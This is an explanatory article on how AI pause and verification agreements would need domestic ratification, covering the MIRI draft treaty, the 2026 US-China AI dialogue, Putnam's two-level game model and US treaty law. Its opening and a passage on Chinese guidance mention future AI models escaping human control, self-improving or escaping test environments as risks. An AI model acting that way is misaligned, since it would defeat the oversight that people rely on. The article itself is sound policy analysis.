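# Domestic ratification of AI pause and verification agreements, and the opposition to them inside governments and firms

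## What AI pause and verification agreements ask for, and whose consent they need

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. They train a model by using specialised chips to run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data until the model performs well across many tasks. Some researchers, executives and politicians think that future models could escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, before anyone knows how to make them safe. They have proposed agreements under which states or firms would slow this work, stop parts of it, or let outsiders check what happens inside data centres.

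An AI pause and verification agreement would need acceptance at home as well as a settlement with a foreign government or a rival firm. Legislators may have to vote for it, agencies to run it, armed forces to accept limits on their own AI programmes, and companies to give up business. Courts may then hear the companies' objections. Any of these groups can block the agreement, weaken it or undo it years later. In law, ratification means a state's final consent to be bound, but it makes sense to count these other approvals as ratification too, because a training limit passed by a legislature would not restrain anyone if no agency enforced it.

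As of early December 2026 no binding AI pause or verification agreement exists.

### Pauses, restrictions, checks and talks

Politicians and reporters use "deal" and "guardrails" for arrangements that differ enormously in what they cost the people who have to live with them.

| Kind | What the parties undertake | What a government must do | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause agreement | To stop or slow specified AI development for a time, or until a condition is met | Define the work that stops, police it, decide when it may resume | Hold back planned training runs while still paying for staff and chips |
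| Lasting restriction | To keep certain AI development off limits with no end date | Pass permanent law and fund an agency to enforce it | Abandon a line of products or research |
| Verification agreement | To let each party check that the others keep their commitments | Admit inspectors, hand over information, protect unrelated secrets | Open buildings and records, perhaps code |
| Dialogue | To keep talking, and perhaps to exchange information | Send officials | Little, unless its government wants incident reports to pass on |

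Companies can also bind themselves. In a pacing agreement, AI companies would jointly slow frontier development while safety work catches up. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is among the American executives who have argued that development may need pacing. According to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express, he proposes placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access to its training pipelines. Such commitments don't need a Senate vote, but boards and investors have to tolerate them, and competition authorities might ask why rivals are agreeing to produce less.

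Dialogues are among the least demanding agreements, and some last. The United States and China have had a standing arrangement for military encounters at sea, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998. Its working group met in Shanghai as recently as November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as their model for AI. They argue that such channels survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get practical benefits from attending. A dialogue doesn't require anyone at home to give up much, so it can start or end without a domestic fight.

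### A demanding deal: the MIRI draft

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025 shows how much an agreement could demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for it, and MIRI's *Summary* goes through its fifteen articles. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI believes that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so the terms are about as strict as the group could make them. A less alarmed government would want a milder text. The halt would last until researchers can proceed safely, potentially for decades. Although this is formally a pause, an investor in an AI company would have trouble distinguishing it from a ban.

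An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would do the daily monitoring.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps chips perform. It prohibits any training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Companies passed these ceilings some time ago. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and by 2025 developers had trained roughly 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Firms could keep selling their existing models but would lose the next, larger ones that their investors are paying for. Someone in government would also need the power to forbid a training run, and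 nobody in Washington clearly has it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the specific authority to monitor, evaluate or hold back frontier models as basically non-existent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, works with the laboratories under voluntary arrangements, so Congress would almost certainly have to legislate.

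Software is hard to monitor, so the draft relies mostly on controlling hardware. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so the rule would cover many institutions that have never worked on frontier models. Intelligence services and police would have to find the chips, using sources such as supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. A defence ministry with its own clusters would face the same monitoring unless negotiators won it an exception. New chips would be controlled at the source, and the technical body would have to approve their sale. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that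 TSMC uses, so the consent of Taiwan and the Netherlands matters as well as that of the United States and China.

Article VIII would affect even researchers who own no large cluster, because it restricts work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or cut the computing power needed to reach them. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each government would have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions. MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information counts as classified from the moment someone produces it. Universities and open-source developers would give up the freedom to publish restricted work, and American ones could sue on free-speech grounds.

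American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve a monitored training run, and the developer would have to report its code and data and give the technical body supervised access. Governments could also request short-notice "challenge inspections" of a covered facility. Security services would be letting a rival's officials into some of the most sensitive buildings in the country. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so while it has two members, either government can refuse one. Opponents of inspection who gained control of one government's seat could therefore block all challenge inspections without leaving the treaty.

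Legislators would also give up some control over the treaty's terms. After ratification, the technical body could revise definitions and thresholds, including the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, unless the Council vetoed the change, and its director-general could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. Article XII authorises sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military operations against anyone trying to build superintelligence, which would involve finance ministries, diplomats and armed forces. To withdraw, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, cooperate in measures to stop it from retaining the capacity to build superintelligence.

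Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgone benefits of AI, the loss of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through verification, and costs to industry and financial markets. They also concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk of such abuse is lower than on the present course. They write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They still favor it because they think racing is worse and half-measures would gain little time. In 2025 they estimated that the United States pausing alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pact without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. American opponents of a pause can also cite the six-month estimate to support their case.

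### From signature to implementation

A treaty of this kind passes through several stages before it changes what anyone does in a data centre.

Signing a treaty fixes its text and shows that a government intends to join. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind the state to its terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and only until it makes clear that it will not join. The opponents who matter at this stage are inside the executive, such as a ministry that will not clear the draft or an adviser who persuades the president not to sign. A president can also sign a treaty without pursuing ratification. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

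Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty. Under the US Constitution, a treaty first needs the advice and consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The president then decides whether to ratify it. The United States enters many other international agreements by legal routes that don't require a two-thirds vote, but these agreements are somewhat less durable. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides whether to ratify treaties.

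An agreement binds its parties once it enters into force, which usually depends on how many states, or which ones, have ratified it. Domestic opponents in one country can therefore delay it for every other country. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has never entered into force. A bilateral AI treaty would be more vulnerable, because a refusal by either country would prevent it from entering into force.

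Implementation is the longest stage and gets the least attention. A government needs domestic law, money and staff to do what it has promised, and opponents who lost earlier can try again to block each of these. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the implementing legislation, which gave the government the powers to carry it out. An AI agreement would have little existing law to build on. Asia Society describes an executive order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give US agencies voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Chinese regulators have stronger powers, since binding rules already let them inspect training data and algorithms. Those rules cover only companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, however, and the Chinese framework that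 lists self-improvement and escape from test environments as risks is only guidance, as the tech analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A cap on training itself would need new law in both countries.

Even a US-China hotline for AI incidents would depend on domestic reporting systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology specialist Paul Triolo pointed out that both countries would need systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

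### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

US and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames its staffing by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials with no technical capacity or authority over frontier models. The channel may also have ended simply because the new administration, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, was lukewarm about the talks and cared more about chip export controls.

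President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef but contains nothing on AI. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

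In September, after Xi's state visit, the White House issued a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe. Two months later these points were still unexplained, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not indicate who would staff the channel or what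 would follow an alert. By then Bessent had described the dialogue, in a speech in New York, as a way to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to communicate about serious incidents. A ChinaTechNews report of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, and the next day in Washington he announced that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report,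 found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent gave one detail of the understanding the same day, that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he speaks first of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" and then of no "major military operation" starting without a human. Only the first wording clearly covers a drone choosing a target. No written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, so there is no text to settle which wording applies. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

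Little had changed by 3 December, when The Korea Times reported that a fourth Trump-Xi meeting was days away. The newspaper said a recent joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

So far, the two governments have announced a dialogue, an incident channel whose rules are unknown, and two oral understandings. No text published by either government limits the size of a training run, requires a company to stop anything, provides for counting or locating chips, allows foreign inspections, sets a penalty for breaking a promise, or addresses ratification or entry into force. Neither the Senate nor the National People's Congress has had an AI agreement between the two countries to vote on.

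## Putnam's model of which agreements can pass at home

Negotiators have to guess what would pass at home before they draft an agreement. Most analysis of what can pass builds on *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), an article by the political scientist Robert Putnam. He starts with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Powerful people in each country opposed these promises, but the governments kept nearly all of them. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. German officials who favoured a stimulus could not beat the Finance Ministry and the central bank on their own, so Chancellor Helmut Schmidt let other leaders appear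 to push him into it. American officials occasionally invited their foreign colleagues to press harder about US oil imports.

Putnam splits an international negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with one another and reach a tentative text. At Level II, each side decides separately whether to ratify it. A national leader has to satisfy people at both levels with the same deal, which can't, for example, raise oil prices for one group and not the other. The two levels overlap in time, because leaders consult at home before they negotiate and an expected rejection can end talks before any vote.

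Putnam also counts informal approval as ratification. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) austerity and the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. The process needn't be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The model can therefore cover China, though outsiders may struggle to tell whose consent is needed there.

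Both sides have to ratify the same text, so an amendment by one legislature amounts to a rejection unless the other side accepts it. Legislators therefore have to compare the text with no agreement, even if they would have written it differently. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a side would ratify on these terms its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one side or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam argues that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap.

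A government can break a promise in two ways. In voluntary defection, it could keep its word but cheats because it expects to gain. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the promise but can't because ratification fails. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised duties on some imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. In the mid-1980s, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that President Ronald Reagan could get a promised deficit cut through Congress, even if he sincerely intended it.

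Putnam's distinction between voluntary defection (cheating) and involuntary defection (failure to win approval at home) matters for AI because most verification proposals address only cheating. Inspectors might find a secret training run, but they can't help if the Senate doesn't ratify the agreement or Congress doesn't fund its enforcement. The two kinds of defection can also be hard to tell apart, because a president who no longer wants an agreement can let the Senate reject it and then blame the Senate.

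### A pause put to 100 senators

Suppose that all 100 senators vote on a pause in AI development, and 20 of them would accept no pause. The other 80 fall into four groups of 20, which would accept any pause of up to 3, 6, 12 and 24 months respectively.

| Length of pause | Votes in favour | Passes if 67 are needed | Passes if 51 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 60 | No | Yes |
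| 12 months | 40 | No | No |
| 24 months | 20 | No | No |

Under the two-thirds rule for treaties, the longest pause that can pass is three months, because anything longer loses the three-month group and drops to 60 votes. Under a simple majority, the longest is six months. If the other country insists on at least five months, perhaps because a shorter pause wouldn't justify the inspections, no treaty can satisfy both sides. A pause of five or six months could still pass by a legal route that needs only a simple majority, or the president could try to win over seven more senators, for instance with side payments.

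Those seven would most plausibly come from the group that would accept no more than three months. Persuading the most committed supporters, the 24-month group, to accept 36 months would not change the outcome, while a much smaller shift among seven cautious senators would produce a treaty.

Each senator's limit depends partly on how much harm they expect from having no agreement. Putnam argues that the win-set is smaller when the people who ratify expect little harm, as they tend to in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. A serious accident with a frontier model could raise that expectation overnight. Publicity can shrink the win-set by drawing in people who worry less about failure, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Public controversy over the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s seems to have left both governments less room to negotiate. President Woodrow Wilson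 sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the country to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

The table also assumes that the senators disagree only about how much pause is too much. Putnam calls such issues homogeneous, meaning that hawks and doves want the same things but differ over how far to risk a breakdown in negotiations to get them. On heterogeneous issues, some opponents think a deal goes too far and others think it doesn't go far enough. Suppose the 24-month group dismissed short pauses as gestures and voted against anything under six months. Three-month and six-month pauses would then get 60 votes each, and no pause of any length could pass.

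Division at home can also help a negotiator, and a divided country may be easier to bargain with than a united one. Putnam gives an abstract example that is easy to apply to AI. Suppose 45 senators would accept a pause but no foreign inspectors, another 45 would accept inspectors but no pause, and ten would accept either. Each deal would get 55 votes, so under simple majority rule the president could offer two agreements abroad. If instead 90 senators would accept only the pause and ten would accept either deal, the inspection deal would get ten votes and the president could offer only the pause.

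### Veto players and control of the agenda

A Senate vote is only one of the approvals an AI agreement would need. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and it makes change harder only if the new player would reject something that all the others would accept, so counting institutions can mislead. In the earlier example, the invented Senate limited the treaty to three months. If the House of Representatives has to pass the implementing law and would tolerate a 12-month pause, it adds no constraint. If the defence department can block the agreement in practice and would tolerate at most two months, the limit falls to two.

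An agreement also has to reach a vote. In the US Senate, treaties go first to the Foreign Relations Committee. A chair who opposes any pause can block a three-month pause by declining to hold a hearing, even if 80 senators would vote for it. Blocking it on the floor would take 34 senators. Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee in the late 1990s, kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from a vote for about two years by not giving it a hearing.

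Presidents have more of this power than committee chairs do. Moravcsik (1994) points out in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* that executives usually control which international proposals reach the domestic agenda. They can refuse to negotiate, which works as a veto without publicity or formal debate. If they do negotiate, they can present the result as a take-it-or-leave-it package and time the vote for when support is strong. In the simple-majority version of the invented Senate, any pause of up to six months could pass. A president who wanted only one month could negotiate that, and senators who preferred six would have to choose between one month and nothing.

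Congress has sometimes deliberately strengthened the executive's bargaining position. After the American Selling Price episode, the Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed an up-or-down vote on trade agreements, so that foreign governments would not have to bargain twice. In exchange, a system of private-sector committees gave interest groups direct contact with the negotiators.

Putnam first treats the negotiator as a neutral broker, then drops the assumption because a leader who dislikes a deal can block it even if it would be ratified. He cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but Wilson refused them. While a US president rejects global AI regulation, as Donald Trump did in Shenzhen, the size of the Senate's win-set (the range of agreements it would ratify) hardly matters.

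### Can a hostile Senate help the president?

A small win-set can be an asset as well as a handicap, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for even $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and can't undo it, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

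Applied to a treaty, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several possible agreements would leave both governments better off than no agreement.
2. Each government would give ground within that range if it were sure the other would not.
3. Domestic ratifiers would reject the terms that one of the negotiators likes least, and she cannot change their minds in time.
4. The other government knows this and believes it.
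5. The other government is not tied to incompatible terms, and can still accept what remains.

The other government should then accept terms close to what the constrained negotiator wanted. Schelling's example is an executive that negotiates within limits set by law when Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change them.

In the invented Senate example, suppose the American president wants the shortest pause available, and the other country wants a long one but would settle for two months. If ratification takes 51 votes, the two governments could agree on anything between two and six months. If it takes 67, the range shrinks to between two and three months, and the president loses only outcomes she didn't want. But if the other country's minimum is five months, the 67-vote rule leaves no possible deal. Schelling listed stalemate among the dangers of the tactic. The constraint also helps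 only if it rules out outcomes the president doesn't want. A president who privately wanted a 12-month pause would get no help from a Senate that would accept at most three.

The other side may be able to loosen the constraint. Schelling notes that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Governments do something similar when they lobby each other's legislators. In 1977, when Italian unions and left-wing parties opposed austerity, an IMF negotiator consulted them directly and reshaped the proposal around long-term investment, while keeping the Fund's short-term demands.

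*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of such bargaining, on subjects including intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the Camp David talks and IMF lending. The studies gave little support to Schelling's tactic, and Peter Evans concluded in the closing chapter that leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately and seldom gained much when they tried. Andrew Moravcsik, who wrote the introduction, argues that this is because executives usually care more about freedom at home than about a slightly better deal abroad. They therefore prefer to loosen domestic constraints, which he calls cutting slack. He allows that tying hands can make sense when the bargaining advantage is worth more than the freedom.

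Later studies of Europe offer more support for Schelling's argument. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints its institutions place on its negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that in negotiations over the EU's own treaties, a hawkish national parliament may have been a bigger source of power than the right to make the first proposal. Governments with a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions at home tended to do best, and highly divided governments did poorly. These studies examined existing constraints, whereas Evans assessed leaders who tried to create them, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. European governments also bargain with each other all the time and know each other's parliaments well, while Washington and Beijing have much less of that knowledge.

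*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) presents a formal model in which both negotiators need domestic ratification. In the model, a heavily constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, provided the other side's constraint is low or medium. When the sides lack full information about each other, the result can be the opposite.

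Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* changes a different assumption, that ratifiers simply compare the deal with no deal, as the invented senators do. In Humphreys's model, they can reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Ratifiers then influence the terms even when they would prefer any deal to none, which usually helps their own side's negotiator. It helps most when they are more extreme than the negotiator on the issue the two governments dispute, and agree with her on the issue the governments agree about.

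Both governments can lose, though, when the negotiators are impatient and compromises are hard to divide. In one of Humphreys' examples, two impatient negotiators would settle at payoffs of 9 and 10. When a patient ratifier holds out for a concession on an issue that one of them cares about intensely, the payoffs fall to 8.3 and 9.7. Two governments rushing to respond to an AI accident might be in a similar position if a Senate committee is in no hurry.

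Elections can also affect which agreements a leader accepts. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a hawkish leader who has more leverage to renegotiate after an election because a hawk can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters choose candidates by what they expect them to do next, this apparent advantage can lead the hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries now. In extreme cases, it leads the hawk to accept worse terms than a dove would.

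This work gives an American president little reason to welcome a hostile Senate in AI talks. The Senate's opposition might improve the terms slightly if China believes the vote count and can make concessions. More likely, it would leave no agreement that both countries would accept.

### Bluffing and guessing about politics abroad

Since a small win-set can bring better terms, negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how small theirs is. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The warning was true, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether such a warning is exaggerated, because each negotiator knows more about politics at home than the other side does.

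The bluff can hurt the negotiator, because a government that doubts whether its partner can ratify will value the partner's promises less and ask for more in return. It may even pretend to doubt so that it can ask for more. So a negotiator has to persuade the other side that the present text will certainly pass and that a slightly worse one will certainly fail. Putnam calls this a "kinky" win-set. Before the Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany on a personal mission and then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length. Carter convinced Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was impossible, but that it could be done by 1981.

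Putnam reports that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad, even though their governments were friendly, and that most American officials didn't understand Schmidt's domestic maneuvering. Chinese officials can read American senators' speeches and count votes, but American officials can't see how the Communist Party leadership, the military and the ministries would settle an argument over inspections. That secrecy doesn't obviously help Beijing, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have trouble convincing others that domestic opposition limits what they can concede. If Chinese diplomats warned truthfully that the People's Liberation Army would refuse foreign inspectors, American negotiators might mistake the warning for a tactic and push until the talks failed.

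Groups that exaggerate what they could never accept do the most harm when a deal has to combine several issues. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each agency sets the demand on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly reject the package. An AI agreement would probably need trades between, say, the length of a pause and the reach of inspections, and a negotiator can't find those trades if everyone exaggerates their limits.

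### When companies hold the technology

In Putnam's model, the national leader is the only formal link between the two levels, and companies appear mainly as domestic interest groups. Putnam admits that this is a simplification, and mentions mining negotiations in which the home and host governments might both privately consult the same multinational. Nvidia is in a similar position with AI chips. It has lobbied Washington over export controls while dealing with Chinese officials over sales, so it can try to shape both countries' win-sets. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, objected that Putnam's approach doesn't distinguish enough between types of domestic and international interaction. A chip company lobbying a foreign ministry works differently from one president pressing another, and an analyst who treats both as "foreign pressure" will miss who has leverage over whom.

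Moravcsik expects negotiations to strengthen executives partly because officials come to know more than their domestic critics. But with frontier AI, the laboratories know the most about what their models can do and what the next training run is for. A president estimating the cost of a six-month pause therefore has to ask the companies that would bear that cost.

Companies can also change the alternative to an agreement while politicians are still debating. In the invented Senate, "no agreement" stays the same until the vote, but a real laboratory that expects a pause can bring forward its largest training run. Senators then vote on a limit that comes too late to stop the most capable model from being trained. Companies can instead bypass the legislature and negotiate a pacing agreement with each other. Their chief executives bargain at Level I and their boards and investors ratify at Level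 II, but the agreement does not bind any state.

To count "votes" for ratification, Putnam has to assume that every form of political power can be measured in a common unit. This works fairly well for senators and perhaps for trade unions. A company has no vote, but it can still put its government in breach by keeping incomplete training records or moving a computing cluster abroad, even if all 100 senators approved the pause.

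## Treaty, statute, executive agreement or pledge

In the invented Senate, a six-month pause could pass by simple majority but not as a treaty. Real presidents face a similar choice between legal forms, which also affects what they must tell Congress, whether a court will enforce the terms against a company, and how easily a later president can withdraw from the agreement.

### The American routes

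In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, and call other binding agreements executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains how these differ from each other and from non-binding pledges.

| Route | Vote needed | What Congress receives | Force in US courts |
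|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The text, before the Senate votes | Equal to a federal statute, except for terms that need legislation to take effect |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, before or after the negotiation | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report | Equal to a federal statute, with the same exception |
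| Sole executive agreement | None | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report | Can override state law, but usually gives way to a federal statute on matters that Congress controls |
| Non-binding instrument | None | The text and its legal basis, but only for some instruments | None |

The Senate can attach conditions to a treaty that change what the United States owes under it or fix how the United States will interpret a term. The president can't ratify the treaty without accepting the conditions, and the other country has to agree to any change in the obligations. In 1795 the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that restricted trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the treaty anyway. China might be less willing to accept a condition that exempted the Pentagon's data centres from inspection.

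Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary legislation. It can vote on a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but more often it authorises a whole class of agreements in advance. The first such law, in 1792, let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign postmasters. In the Senate, a bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, more than a simple majority. With all 100 senators voting, this route needs only seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, and it also needs the approval of the House of Representatives. The six-month pause in the invented Senate had exactly 60 supporters, just enough to end debate.

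For a sole executive agreement, the president relies on constitutional powers such as command of the armed forces. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that moved Americans' financial claims against Iran out of US courts, partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements. Mulligan finds it unclear what courts would do if Congress opposed an agreement and the president's authority was doubtful. Presidents can also make executive agreements under a treaty that the Senate has already approved. An AI treaty could therefore let later presidents agree to new training thresholds without another two-thirds Senate vote, if senators were willing to give up that control.

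Executive agreements far outnumber treaties. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, a draft chapter of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Of all the international agreements the United States reached between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute and only 5.5 per cent on the president's authority alone.

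No court has drawn a clear line between matters that require a treaty and matters that don't. When opponents argued that NAFTA should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that this was a political question, not one for judges. State Department officials decide by weighing eight factors, which conflict in the case of AI. A pause would affect the whole country, might override state AI laws and would probably need legislation, all of which favour a treaty, as does past practice on arms control. A short pause that two governments needed quickly after an accident would look more like an executive agreement.

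### What the president has to tell Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because members worried that presidents were using executive agreements to bypass the Senate, sometimes without telling Congress at all. The original Act gave the secretary of state 60 days after an agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), amendments that took effect in September 2023 require the secretary to send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees, every month, the agreements concluded in the previous month. These include agreements not yet in force, and each must come with a detailed account of its legal authority. The State Department also has to publish many of the texts. Opponents of an AI agreement might therefore read it before it bound the United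 States and could try to pass a law against it, though the Act gives them no veto.

The amended Act also covers a non-binding instrument if it could significantly affect US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used such a letter to request the text of detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the secretary later supplied it. Committee leaders could request the rules of the US-China AI incident channel in the same way, if officials have written any.

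The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit could fall outside the Act for two reasons. The Act requires officials to put oral international agreements into writing, but it has no equally explicit rule for non-binding oral promises. It also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. But this exemption doesn't cover every instrument on a military subject. The State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, citing the president's general authority over diplomacy.

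The State Department doesn't always comply. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations to the department, including that it report more promptly and completely. The publisher of the legal website Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal court allowed the case to proceed.

### Does frontier AI count as an armament?

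A 1961 law restricts how the United States can agree to arms limits. Its current version, section 2573 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prohibits action under any Act that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the limit comes through a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. The law covered any limit until Congress added the quoted phrase in 1994.

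Whether the section would apply to an AI agreement depends on whom the agreement restrains. A training cap that covered only commercial laboratories would not limit any armed force, and a general-purpose model isn't obviously an armament just because soldiers use it. The MIRI draft's limits, however, also cover defence ministries and could affect intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons. A lawyer for the Senate would have a good argument that the draft limits the armed forces in a militarily significant way.

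A president who wanted to avoid the section could plausibly argue that a non-binding pledge doesn't oblige the United States to do anything, or that the section restricts only action under an "Act" and so doesn't apply when the president relies on constitutional powers. Before 1994 the text referred to "any other law", which was arguably broader. A court might never settle the point, since judges have usually avoided disputes of this kind.

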